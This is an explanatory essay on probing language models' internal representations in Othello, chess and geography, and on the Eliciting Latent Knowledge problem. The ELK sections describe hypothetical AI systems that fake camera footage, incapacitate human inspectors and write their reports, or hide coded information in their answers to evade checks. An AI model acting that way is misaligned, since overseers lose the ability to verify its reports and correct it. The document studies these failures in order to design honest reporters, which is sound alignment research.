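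A little algebra shows why the wording matters. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". Let $t$ be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. If black is +1 and white is −1, the colour of the disc is

$$c = m \times t .$$

| Whose turn | Disc is | $m$ | $t$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | mine | +1 | +1 | black |
| Black's | yours | −1 | +1 | white |
| White's | mine | +1 | −1 | white |
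| White's | yours | −1 | −1 | black |

Suppose a linear probe can read both $m$ and $t$ perfectly, and gives the score $s = am + dt + b$, where a positive score means black. The two black rows require $a + d + b > 0$ and $-a - d + b > 0$. Adding these gives $2b > 0$. The two white rows require $a - d + b < 0$ and $-a + d + b < 0$, which add up to $2b < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies both, so the linear probe must fail even though the activation contains both $m$ and $t$. A network with a hidden layer can compute the product $mt$, which explains the earlier success of the non-linear probe. Training separate linear probes for black's turns and white's turns would also have worked, because $t$ is then constant.

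The linear black-and-white probe still got three squares in four right, but that score is no evidence that the model tracks colour changes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a classifier that didn't use the model. Its inputs were who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, and it never computed which discs had changed colour. It reached 80% accuracy, while the linear black-and-white probe scored 74% in the same tests. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe scored 99%, against 81% for the classifier.

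The original labels were all correct, but they described the board from a spectator's point of view. The model represents it from the point of view of the player about to move, because it has to find that player's legal moves. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They also imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. Such a neuron would represent distance non-linearly, but it would be a linear representation of the squared distance used in Newton's law of gravity.

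The new directions also made editing easier. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors, and adding the "empty" direction erased a disc with an average of 0.02 errors.

Othello is a mild case of *ontology mismatch*, in which a model's concepts differ from human ones. A one-line formula converts between the two descriptions, so the researchers could relabel millions of positions automatically. They also knew the information was in the model, because the non-linear probe had found it. A researcher probing for whether a complicated plan is safe would have no such formula to try. If their linear probe scored 75%, they could not easily tell whether the model lacked the answer or the labels used the wrong concept.

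### Does the model use the board to choose its moves?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the model often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. Simpler rules about the remaining gaps may be enough late in the game, when most squares are full. Editing the model's board still worked at that stage, with an average of 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the edit, so the team suspected that the model uses more than one method.

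Later papers differ on how much Othello models rely on shortcuts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined how models adapt to new tasks, on the reasoning that a model that has learned the true state should adapt easily to tasks that depend on it. It found that the Othello model relied on heuristics instead of the state. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without labels. In *MetaOthello* (2026), linear "mine", "yours" and "empty" probes also worked on models trained on several versions of Othello with different rules, though somewhat less well than on models trained on a single game. These results are compatible, since a model can represent the board accurately and still rely on shortcuts for much of what it does.

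*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained models on 16 million human chess games, one character at a time. For each square, a linear probe chose among 13 possibilities (empty, or one of six pieces in either colour). It was right 99.6% of the time on unseen games, against 74.7% for a probe on a network with random weights. Karvonen also labelled the colours "mine" and "yours", with separate probes for white's and black's moves. Another probe distinguished strong players from weak ones with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% on the random network, although the game records given to the model contained no ratings.

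Karvonen then deleted a piece from the model's internal board, choosing one that the model was about to move, and left the game record unchanged. Without the edit, 40.5% of the model's moves were legal on the board with the piece missing. The illegal moves were typically attempts to move that piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. The deletion also blurred the positions of other pieces, which may account for some of the remaining errors.

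Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They trained 24 chess models, then had an opponent play legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. Models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. But the opponent provoked an illegal move in 97.2% of games against a standard model trained on 10 million random games.

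Their board probes seemed to have little to do with these failures. Choosing moves that confused the probe was a weak way to provoke illegal replies. When that strategy did work against the standard model trained on 16 million human games, 81% of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read. This is partly good news for anyone who hopes to build a reporter, because the probe's board correctly ruled out most of the illegal moves that the model played.

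Balogh and Jelasity also calculated the direction in which a small change to the activation would most improve the probe's prediction of the board, and the direction that would most improve the next-move prediction. The two were almost at right angles. They take this as evidence that the board plays little causal role. But they probed only the last layer, where a model may have finished using the board. Karvonen's probes were most accurate at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16, and the deletion test changed the moves. The two studies are therefore consistent with a model that uses the board in its middle layers but doesn't follow it reliably.

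Whether to call this a "world model" depends partly on what the term implies. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the editing tests on Othello-GPT show that the model learned a representation of the board and uses it in prediction. It objects to inferring understanding from a "world model", as the AI researcher Andrew Ng did with qualifications. Using the term adds no evidence beyond the results of the editing tests.

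### Maps and timelines

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for something similar in general language models, where the "state" was the location of real places and the dates of real people and events. They fed names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra" to Llama 2 models, recorded the activation at the last token, and trained linear probes to predict either latitude and longitude or a date. They scored the probes with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect predictions give 1.

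Garg later calculated how much the spelling of a name gives away, using a classifier that saw only fragments of two to four characters.

| What the probe predicts | Probe on Llama 2 70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.16 |
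| Date of news headlines | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Most of these probes detect much more than the spelling of names. The exception is New York, where names often contain a borough or a street number, and the model's score is within the margin of error of the spelling score. This result gives little evidence yet of the detailed maps of individual cities that Gurnee and Tegmark suggested larger models might eventually form.

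Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether a model might represent only which country a place is in, with the probe learning from its labels where each country belongs on the map. They left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place tested, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing scores 0.5 and lower is better. Leaving countries out raised the score for Llama 2 70B from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark interpreted this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

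Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, extended the objection using static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors for the words in a place name gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79. Llama 2 7B scored about 0.90 on the same places. But a predictor given only the correct country scored about 0.96 on a similar set, so a high score is weak evidence that a model has a detailed map. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, probes on every kind of representation did worse than guessing the average position.

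*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for the maps. How often two place names appear together in text depends mostly on how far apart the places are, and the same goes for dates. The paper proves that this pattern is enough to produce map-like and timeline-like arrangements in word-vector models, and it finds similar arrangements in larger language models.

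Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack world models, and a map derived from word statistics may still be a map. Probes on Llama 2 located places much more precisely than probes on the Wikipedia vectors, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km, and ordered them better within countries. Gurnee and Tegmark also found that changing the value of a single neuron altered the decade the model predicted for a song, film or book. But these probes could not place a city on a continent for which they had no labels. That limit matters more for a reporter than whether the representation is called a map, because a reporter has to work beyond its training set.

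### From closed games to open questions

In Othello, the moves determine the board completely, so the labels are exact, a perfect score is possible, and bad labels can't explain a probe's errors. A program can also relabel all the positions when a researcher thinks of a better way to label them, as Nanda and colleagues did. The best results show that a model can learn an accurate representation of something that isn't explicit in its training data, and that a linear probe can recover it.

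Games also suit probing better than open questions do. The legal moves in Othello depend on the board, so training rewards a model for tracking it at every step. Whether a scientific claim is true may have much less effect on which word comes next. Even in Othello, the quality of the representation depends on the training data. The non-linear probe's error rate was 1.7% for the model trained on 20 million random games and 9.4% for the one trained on about 112,000 championship games.

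Even within one game, such as chess, a model that performs well from some starting positions can do worse from others. One of Balogh and Jelasity's more reliable models was trained on 16 million human chess games. Their strongest opponent forced it to make an illegal move in about 38% of games that began with familiar openings, and in 86% of games that began with 30 random moves by each player.

The game results extend beyond models trained only on games. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) describes 737 linear probes for chess on ordinary Qwen and Mistral chat models, and concludes that these models also learn a representation of the game. A program can still check every probe's output.

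Anyone who carefully plays out the moves of an Othello game on a board will arrive at the true position, so in every training and test example, the correct label matches what a careful observer would believe. A reporter that learned to predict the observer's belief would score as well as one that learned to report the board.

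## Why can correct training answers teach a reporter what people would believe?

The same ambiguity arises outside games. Researchers can usually be sure of a label only when they understand the case, and in those cases their beliefs match the truth. Christiano and colleagues work through the problem with their diamond-guarding AI, which runs an imaginary building called the SmartVault.

### The SmartVault

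The SmartVault has many sensors and machines. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they can't operate the machines well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI operates them. The AI's predictor takes the first part of the camera's video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. The AI tries many sequences, scores each predicted video with a model of how people would rate it, and carries out the sequence with the best score.

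The score depends only on the video, so a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera can score as well as one that keeps the diamond in place. The search may therefore select the plan with the picture, even without any intention to deceive.

The owners could install more cameras, including cameras that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a capable enough system might fool all the sensors at once, and the owners would be permanently competing with their own AI. Sending a person to look doesn't solve the problem either, because in the worst case the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

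The predictor first computes what is going on in the vault and then turns the result into a video. The reporter is a second output, or *head*, attached after the first step. To train it, the owners let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI may tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. People then answer questions about each case, and the reporter learns to match their answers.

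Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that training a reporter on correct answers would work. The predictor already has to understand the situation, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that understanding into words. They worry that another kind of reporter would do equally well in training.

### Two reporters with the same score

To describe both reporters exactly, they assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a *Bayes net*. This is a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which, with probabilities attached. If you know the values of some variables, you can calculate how likely each value of the others is. The predictor and the people use different nets. For example, people may have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while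 the predictor may have a variable for what is at each point in space.

A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. To say where the diamond is, it finds the points that contain diamond and checks which human option they fall under. A *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then uses a copy of the human net to work out what people would conclude from them.

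Christiano and colleagues make the difference precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Suppose that this grid is the entire world. The predictor tracks every cell, but people see only how many cells are on in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They have learned to explain changes in these counts by objects, including a "D", which adds five to a count and moves diagonally. A D is really a particular pattern of cells. When someone asks whether there is a D at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories $w$ that contain the pattern:

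$$P_{\text{translator}} = \sum_{w} P_{\text{AI}}(w) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \text{ contains the pattern} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The human simulator replaces the check for the pattern with what people would believe after seeing the counts $o(w)$:

$$P_{\text{simulator}} = \sum_{w} P_{\text{AI}}(w) \times P_{\text{human}}\big(D \mid o(w)\big).$$

Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.1 to a history with a real D and 0.9 to a history with something else that produces the same counts. People who saw those counts would be 99% sure of a D. The direct translator answers 0.1 and the human simulator answers 0.99. (The numbers are invented.)

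In the vault, the two reporters compare as follows:

| Case | Diamond still there? | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A door locks and the robber leaves | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A robber carries the diamond out in full view | no | no | no | no |
| A robber clumsily tapes a photo over the lens and takes the diamond | no | no | no | no |
| A plan nobody can follow swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | no | none | no | yes |

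Both reporters fit every label, so the labels don't favor either one. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay for general readers, compares the outcome to a coin flip. The essay also explains that asking such a system whether it is honest doesn't help, because an honest system would answer yes, and so would one that says whatever the questioner is most likely to believe.

A predictor whose videos include people needs some model of how people behave. A reporter attached to it could use that model, which may save much of the work of simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues don't rely on this, because they think a reporter might also learn to model people by itself.

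### Mistakes in the labels

So far every label has been correct. Suppose a labeller misses a well-hidden theft and marks the diamond as safe. The direct translator answers that it isn't safe and training penalises it, while the human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches the label. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, count against both reporters because neither can predict them. Only mistakes that follow a pattern favour the simulator. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later formalised this point as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

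Very few such mistakes may be enough to teach the reporter to simulate people. For a training set of 10,000 labels to contain none, the error rate has to be well below one in 10,000, and for a billion labels it has to be below one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies. Training could penalise only answers that people are confident are wrong. A second AI could point out how a labeller might be mistaken, and people could leave doubtful cases unlabelled. Researchers could also look for the few examples that push the reporter most strongly towards simulation, then recheck or drop them.

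*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doesn't treat label errors as the main obstacle, because a reporter can become a human simulator even when the labels are perfect. A method that favoured the direct translator when trained on perfect labels would probably also tolerate a few wrong ones.

### Labels for cases that fool an observer

The obvious remedy is to label some cases like the last row of the table, which requires a source of truth that doesn't depend on what an observer can see. If someone knows that the diamond is a fake and labels the case "no", a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong and the direct translator gets it right. Such labels therefore favor the translator during training, which is an advantage over labels that only record an observer's judgement. The translator can still lose points when the predictor is wrong, because it can only report what the predictor has worked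 out.

But these labels rule out only reporters whose answers don't match them. A reporter could simulate someone better informed than the observer. Can any set of labels exclude every such reporter?

Christiano and colleagues treat this as a game. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it has the information to know this. The builder can reply that the breaker's description of that world is inconsistent, or that the training would produce a good reporter there. If the reply fails, the proposal is defeated, however unlikely that world is.

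One proposal is to have a trusted operator run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what happened. The operator has an advantage because they chose the actions for a purpose. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong.

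The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. A person can still understand number 9, so this reporter finds it and matches the operator's label. It can't check every possibility, but it only has to recognise what the predictor recognised. If both miss an attack, the direct translator also gets the case wrong, so training doesn't favour either reporter. Later, the vault's AI may find an attack that relies on a fact about transistors no person knows and corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The predictor accounts for the attack, but the reporter still uses only human concepts, so it outputs that the diamond is safe.

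**AI systems could help people label training examples** by teaching them relevant knowledge they lack. Proposals for doing this safely, such as *iterated amplification* and debate between AI systems, work roughly by breaking a hard question into parts that a person can check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work. An operator who had learned about the transistors could then use them to tamper with the camera and label the result correctly, and a reporter limited to the old human concepts would get that example wrong.

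The breaker objects that people might need more computing than the predictor to learn the same things. The predictor learned by *gradient descent*, an automatic procedure that makes many small adjustments to a network to improve its predictions, while people learn by proposing explanations and testing them. For example, it might cost much more to train a system that explains why a protein folds as it does than to train one that only predicts its shape. Christiano and colleagues want a method that costs little more than training the vault's AI without any safeguards, because otherwise developers would have a strong incentive to skip it. On that budget, people may never catch up with the predictor. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people the budget can produce would then pass every test those people could set, but fail on attacks that even they don't understand.

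In a related approach, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under levels of oversight from weak to strong, then asks for answers that would satisfy an "ideal" evaluator. The model can learn from this training how answers should change as the evaluator improves. But no real evaluator is ideal, so the method depends on how the model interprets "ideal". It could mean someone who knows the truth, or only the best-informed person the model can infer from its training data.

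**Adopting the best model that optimisation can find.** If gradient descent learns things that people can't learn as cheaply, people might let it choose what they should believe. This is *imitative generalisation*. A search goes through possible changes $z$ to the human net and looks for the one that would let people, with AI help, make the best predictions. It also gives some weight to how plausible people find the change. One way to write this is

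$$\max_z \;\Big[\log P_{\text{human}}(z) + \sum_i \log P_{\text{human}}(\text{video}_i \mid \text{start}_i, \text{actions}_i, z)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over recorded videos and $P_{\text{human}}$ gives the probabilities that people would assign. The operator then runs the vault and labels the results with the improved net. In the best case, people would understand everything that the available computing could discover, and a reporter that simulated less informed people would be caught.

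The counterexample is that the best net may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

### When the familiar concepts are missing

The search was meant to add to what people know, such as facts about transistors, and leave ideas like "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the search rewards good predictions of the video, and the net that predicts best may not use those ideas. It might also keep a variable labeled "diamond" but change what it tracks, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People would then have an excellent model of the video but no way to read from it whether the diamond is safe. This is a severe ontology mismatch. The mismatch in Othello was mild because a one-line formula converted between the two sets of concepts.

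An AI's concepts could differ from people's in several ways. An AI might think in terms of atoms while people think in terms of solid objects, though Christiano and colleagues offer this as an illustration and doubt that it is the most likely case. An AI might also work at a higher level than people do, and predict society from principles about how ideas spread, without reference to what any individual believes. They worry most about a tangle of learned regularities that people wouldn't recognise as concepts.

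Even when an AI's concepts don't match ours, some answers are clearly right or wrong. Suppose an AI models the world as constantly changing physical fields, and a person asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should say yes, although nothing in its own model stays the same from one minute to the next. If someone has replaced it with an identical chair, it would be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. A reporter has to distinguish cases where things look normal for the ordinary reason from cases where somebody made them look normal. It can do this without settling what makes something the same chair. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, starts from the same distinction, between a diamond that the model predicts will stay and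 one that it predicts will only appear to stay.

People might still be able to work out what an unfamiliar net means. Christiano and colleagues compare the task to receiving the computer code for a simulation of our own universe. Civilisation might take tens of thousands of years to discover the code unaided, but people given the code could watch it run and perhaps match its parts to everyday objects within a few years. The right match might be obvious once someone found it. But nobody has described a general way to recognise the right match for whatever net training might produce, and training a reporter to find it could again produce either a translator or a simulator. Christiano and colleagues therefore turn from improving the labels to penalising the reporter, for instance for its size or the time it takes to answer.

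### Labels that fit the wrong reading

Direct translation itself is also open to objection. A translator works like a dictionary that links words such as "diamond" to parts of the network. Training checks the translator's answers but not its dictionary, and more than one dictionary may give the right answers. *ELK Thought Dump*, a collection of notes by a researcher who worked on the problem, treats this question of how to assign meaning as central to the problem.

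A wrong dictionary can easily fit the labels by chance, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a network has a million parts, each randomly on or off in every case and unrelated to diamonds. With 30 labelled cases, the chance that a given part matches all the labels is one in $2^{30}$, or about one in a billion, so probably none does. But Christiano and colleagues also imagine a translator that detects the diamond by testing whether two particular parts are equal. A million parts make about 500 billion pairs, and for about 466 of them this test would match all 30 labels by chance. Another 20 labels would eliminate nearly all of these pairs.

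More data therefore rules out accidental matches, but it doesn't help if some part of the network tracks a different property that agrees with the label in every training case, such as whether the room would look undisturbed to a person watching the video. A dictionary that links "the diamond is safe" to that part fits all the labels but gives the wrong answer when the video is perfectly faked.

A linear probe can act as a human simulator if the model already represents what people would believe. With a few thousand weights, the probe is far too small to reproduce a person's reasoning, but it only needs to read that representation. It is reasonable to suspect that a language model that learned from human writing has one, and labels on cases that people judge correctly can't show whether the probe is reading it.

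### Should one conceivable failure be enough?

All three proposals for better labels fail by the standard of the game. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* applied the same standard to 197 proposals from a public contest and grouped them by the counterexamples against them.

The main argument for such a strict test is that there may be no time to correct a mistake. A method that works while people can check an AI's plans may stop working soon after they no longer can, perhaps without warning, and current models may be too weak for the problem to appear in experiments. Researchers can also test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to build one, and a simple imaginary predictor is easier to reason about than a real network.

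A drawback of the standard is that it treats a failure that would almost never happen the same as one that would happen every time. The counterexamples show that correct labels don't guarantee a direct translator, but not how often training would produce something else. A forum comment, *Strongly disagree that this reward signal is necessary or sufficient to solve ELK*, objects on these grounds to the idea that only perfect feedback can produce an honest system. It raises the possibility that a model could learn to answer from its knowledge of the world even if its rewards for honesty were only mostly correct. The SmartVault argument doesn't rule this out. The network might learn translation first because it is easier, and a few wrong labels might not be enough to change that.

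Correct labels alone can't guarantee that a reporter works, which matters to anyone who needs a guarantee before handing important decisions to an AI. A particular reporter may still work on a particular model, but researchers have to test it to find out, and the counterexamples are useful for designing the test. It should include cases that would fool an observer but where the researchers know the truth, and preferably cases that rely on knowledge the labellers lacked.

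Christiano and colleagues would relax their own standard if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice. They would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if even one reported tampering. They wouldn't take a majority vote, because a reporter that works in training and fails later is most likely to fail by giving the answer people would believe. If most of the reporters answer that the diamond is safe and one answers that it is gone, that one may be the only direct translator among them. This reasoning wouldn't hold if training had rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others.

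## Can any training rule guarantee an honest reporter?

If a direct translator and a human simulator both match every label, the labels can't separate them. A training rule can still favour one of them by taking into account more than the answers. Christiano and colleagues examine five ways to do this, each of which adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{error on labelled questions} + \lambda \times \text{penalty} .$$

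The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. With perfect labels the two reporters have the same error, so training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. The hard part is finding a property that is always larger in human simulators than in honest reporters.

### Five penalties

One candidate rule penalises the reporter's complexity, measured for example by the sum of its squared weights. This might favour a translator, which needs only a dictionary from the AI's concepts to human ones, over a human simulator, which has to contain a model of how people reason about the world. But unlike the human simulator, the dictionary grows with the AI's model of the world. In the Game of Life example, a translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind a "D". If the objects people recognise were patterns of a million cells, the translator would have to store all million, while the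 human rule for how such an object moves would grow much less.

Favoring reporters that use less computing time looks more promising. To answer a single question, a simulator must work out what people would conclude from the whole video, while a translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. The predictor's size is a problem here too, because with $10^{13}$ variables even a lookup may involve a great many of them. However, inference about a complicated world is never perfect, so a simulator has to keep computing to reduce its errors. The translator can reuse the predictor's inference instead, and this advantage may grow as the predictor gets larger.

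The honest reporter's computational advantage disappears if the training questions take little computation to answer from the video. Harder questions don't automatically restore it, since neither reporter could answer a question that depends on breaking a code. Researchers would need questions that are hard to answer from the video but whose answers the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset, and they found this approach more hopeful than any of the proposals they had considered earlier.

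A third penalty would count the reporter's own computation plus all the computation behind the activations it reads. The predictor produces the video last, so a translator that reads earlier activations can receive a smaller penalty than a simulator, which needs the finished video. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, and the screen later tears in view of the camera. The translator can answer "no" once the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator can't until the predictor has produced the video of the tear.

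Sometimes the order is reversed, and the predictor works out what people will believe before it works out what will happen. Suppose the robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will go ahead with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Partway through the predictor's computation, it may be unclear whether the theft will happen but already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favors it, and the reporter then answers "safe" when the camera hides a theft, which is the case it is meant to catch.

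The fourth penalty would apply to reporters that work with many predictors, since a translator fits only one. A translator that detects the diamond by comparing two particular variables would produce gibberish if those variables meant something else. A simulator works with any predictor that represents the video and the actions in the same way. The rationale for the penalty is that a correct translator reveals a lot about the predictor's structure, so describing the predictor and translator together might take fewer parameters than describing the predictor and a simulator.

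A simulator can avoid this penalty by storing a description of the predictor it expects, comparing a random part of it with the actual predictor before each answer, and outputting nonsense if the two don't match. It then works with exactly one predictor. The description takes up few parameters if the predictor is simple to describe, like a physics simulation in which a vast number of atoms obey the same few laws. Christiano and colleagues don't regard this counterexample as fully settled, because a predictor of the real world also has to describe the starting conditions, including information about human psychology, and those are not simple.

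The last penalty compares answers across many cases. A human simulator's answers may each be plausible but inconsistent with one another. Suppose that repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory is the first step in an attack on the camera. When the predictor detects this access pattern, it gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% chance. People can see the pattern but attach no importance to it, so they give each explanation a 1% chance. In about half of these cases the diamond looks safe, and the simulator divides the probability evenly between the two explanations because people find them equally plausible.

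| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Successful defence | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | under 1% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and successful defence almost never occur together, although neither prevents the other in the vault. Training could penalise such unexplained correlations.

A more elaborate simulator could look for these correlations and adjust its answers to remove them. It would need to know where human expectations go wrong, which seems to require running the enormous predictor many times. But a model only twice as large as the human one might reveal many of the same errors, and it would use negligible compute compared with a predictor a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues call their case against consistency checks "very far from watertight".

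Most of these counterexamples assume a predictor so large that translating its concepts is harder than simulating a person, and real networks may not be like that. A penalty may also help even if it doesn't select a translator outright. If the reporter with the lowest penalty has to do some translation along the way, researchers might be able to extract that part. Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers fit together because the predictor's own variables do, while a simulator searches for a story that fits. But the group had no definition of "why" precise enough to use in training. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

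### Ideas from the prize contest

In a public contest in early 2022, the Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 for ideas that overcame every counterexample it had published. It also awarded 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

Several contestants wanted to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. When a safe diamond and a hacked camera produce identical videos, a human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a translator gives different answers. But a simulator can also vary its answers with the predictor's state without making them any more accurate. It can work out which situations people would consider possible given the video, then use the predictor's state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that determines which of those situations it describes.

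The most popular winning idea was to require that the reporter's answers be useful to another AI. A second model might have to use those answers, given in human terms, to predict the future or reconstruct the predictor's activations. A simulator discards whatever people wouldn't notice, so its answers should be less useful. However, a reporter can hide information in its answers. It could use different wordings as a code, which training could prevent by allowing only a few fixed answers. A code that uses facts nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, is harder to prevent. Whether someone has tampered with the camera may itself be such a fact, in which case the reporter could use its answer about tampering as part of the code.

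In a related proposal, the predictor translates its state into human concepts, a second AI uses those concepts to reason about the situation, and the predictor uses the result. Honest translation would let the predictor hand over some of its work. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that describes an invented room with a computer in the corner that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs. If the computer's output determines what happens next in the story, the second AI will do the calculation. This could be a very efficient use of the second AI, but the description would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

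Other contestants proposed training a series of increasingly capable predictors and adapting the reporter from each one to the next. For a simple predictor, translation may be the easiest way to answer, and small updates might then be enough to keep the reporter translating. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The approach runs into difficulty if a predictor acquires a second way of predicting, such as tracking whole objects in the Game of Life as well as individual cells. The reporter would then have to learn to translate the new representation all at once, and simulating people may be easier for that part. The resulting reporter would translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate people for the rest, depending on how the predictor stored each fact.

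The contest also produced an early proposal similar to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. The centre objected that the simplest way to fit labels from increasingly careful evaluators may be to model how each evaluator produced its labels. There is no reason to expect such a model to behave sensibly when asked to imitate an evaluator that could never have produced any of its training data.

### The weather reporter

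Friedl and colleagues prove results about a whole class of training methods, rather than finding a counterexample to each proposal. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which extend the Bayes nets in the vault example by adding decisions and rewards. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for the reward. An arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides.

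Their first example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question $Q$ and a report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and gives an answer $D$. Whether the sun was shining, $Y$, affects the measurements but isn't in the report. Sunshine is *latent* for the developers because they see the same report as the AI. They can check an answer about temperature directly, but the reward can't depend directly on $Y$, so the diagram has no arrow from $Y$ to the reward.

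The agent also has to cope with changes in its circumstances, which Friedl and colleagues call distributional shifts. The reports might start coming from a hotter country, or the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". An agent is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every such shift. If the reward depends on the actual weather, a robustly capable agent that learns the gauge has jammed stops repeating "no wind" and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

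An answer is *truthful* if it matches the world:

$$D = Y .$$

It is *honest* if it is the agent's own best guess:

$$D = \arg\max_y \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) .$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes, $\Pr_A$ is probability according to the agent's own model of the world, and $\arg\max$ picks the value of $y$ with the highest probability. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make a wrong call that is honest but untruthful, because the referee lacks information. A referee who wrongly suspects perfectly accurate linesmen of taking bribes and overrules them will sometimes do the same, because of a bad model of the world.

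### When honest answers are true

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both kinds of mistake. Suppose the agent's observations $o$ always determine the true answer $y^*$, so that $y^*$ has probability 1 given $o$. Let $\delta$ be the largest expected reward the agent loses under any shift, compared with the best possible policy. Then there is a threshold $\delta^*$ such that whenever $\delta < \delta^*$, the agent's best guess is always true, so honest and truthful answers are the same.

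The proof builds on an earlier result by two of the researchers, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They showed that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under every shift must have learned a nearly correct causal model of its environment. The errors in its probabilities are at most proportional to $\delta$, so for some constant $C$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y^* \mid o) \;\ge\; 1 - C\delta .$$

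When $C\delta$ is below one half, the agent assigns the truth a higher probability than all the alternatives combined. If $C$ were 10 and $\delta$ were 0.02, it would assign the truth a probability of at least 0.8. The result holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and in which the agent's answer affects only its reward.

This is encouraging because developers who reward true answers from a capable, well-informed agent are also rewarding honest ones, but someone has to decide which answers are true.

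### When the evaluator makes mistakes

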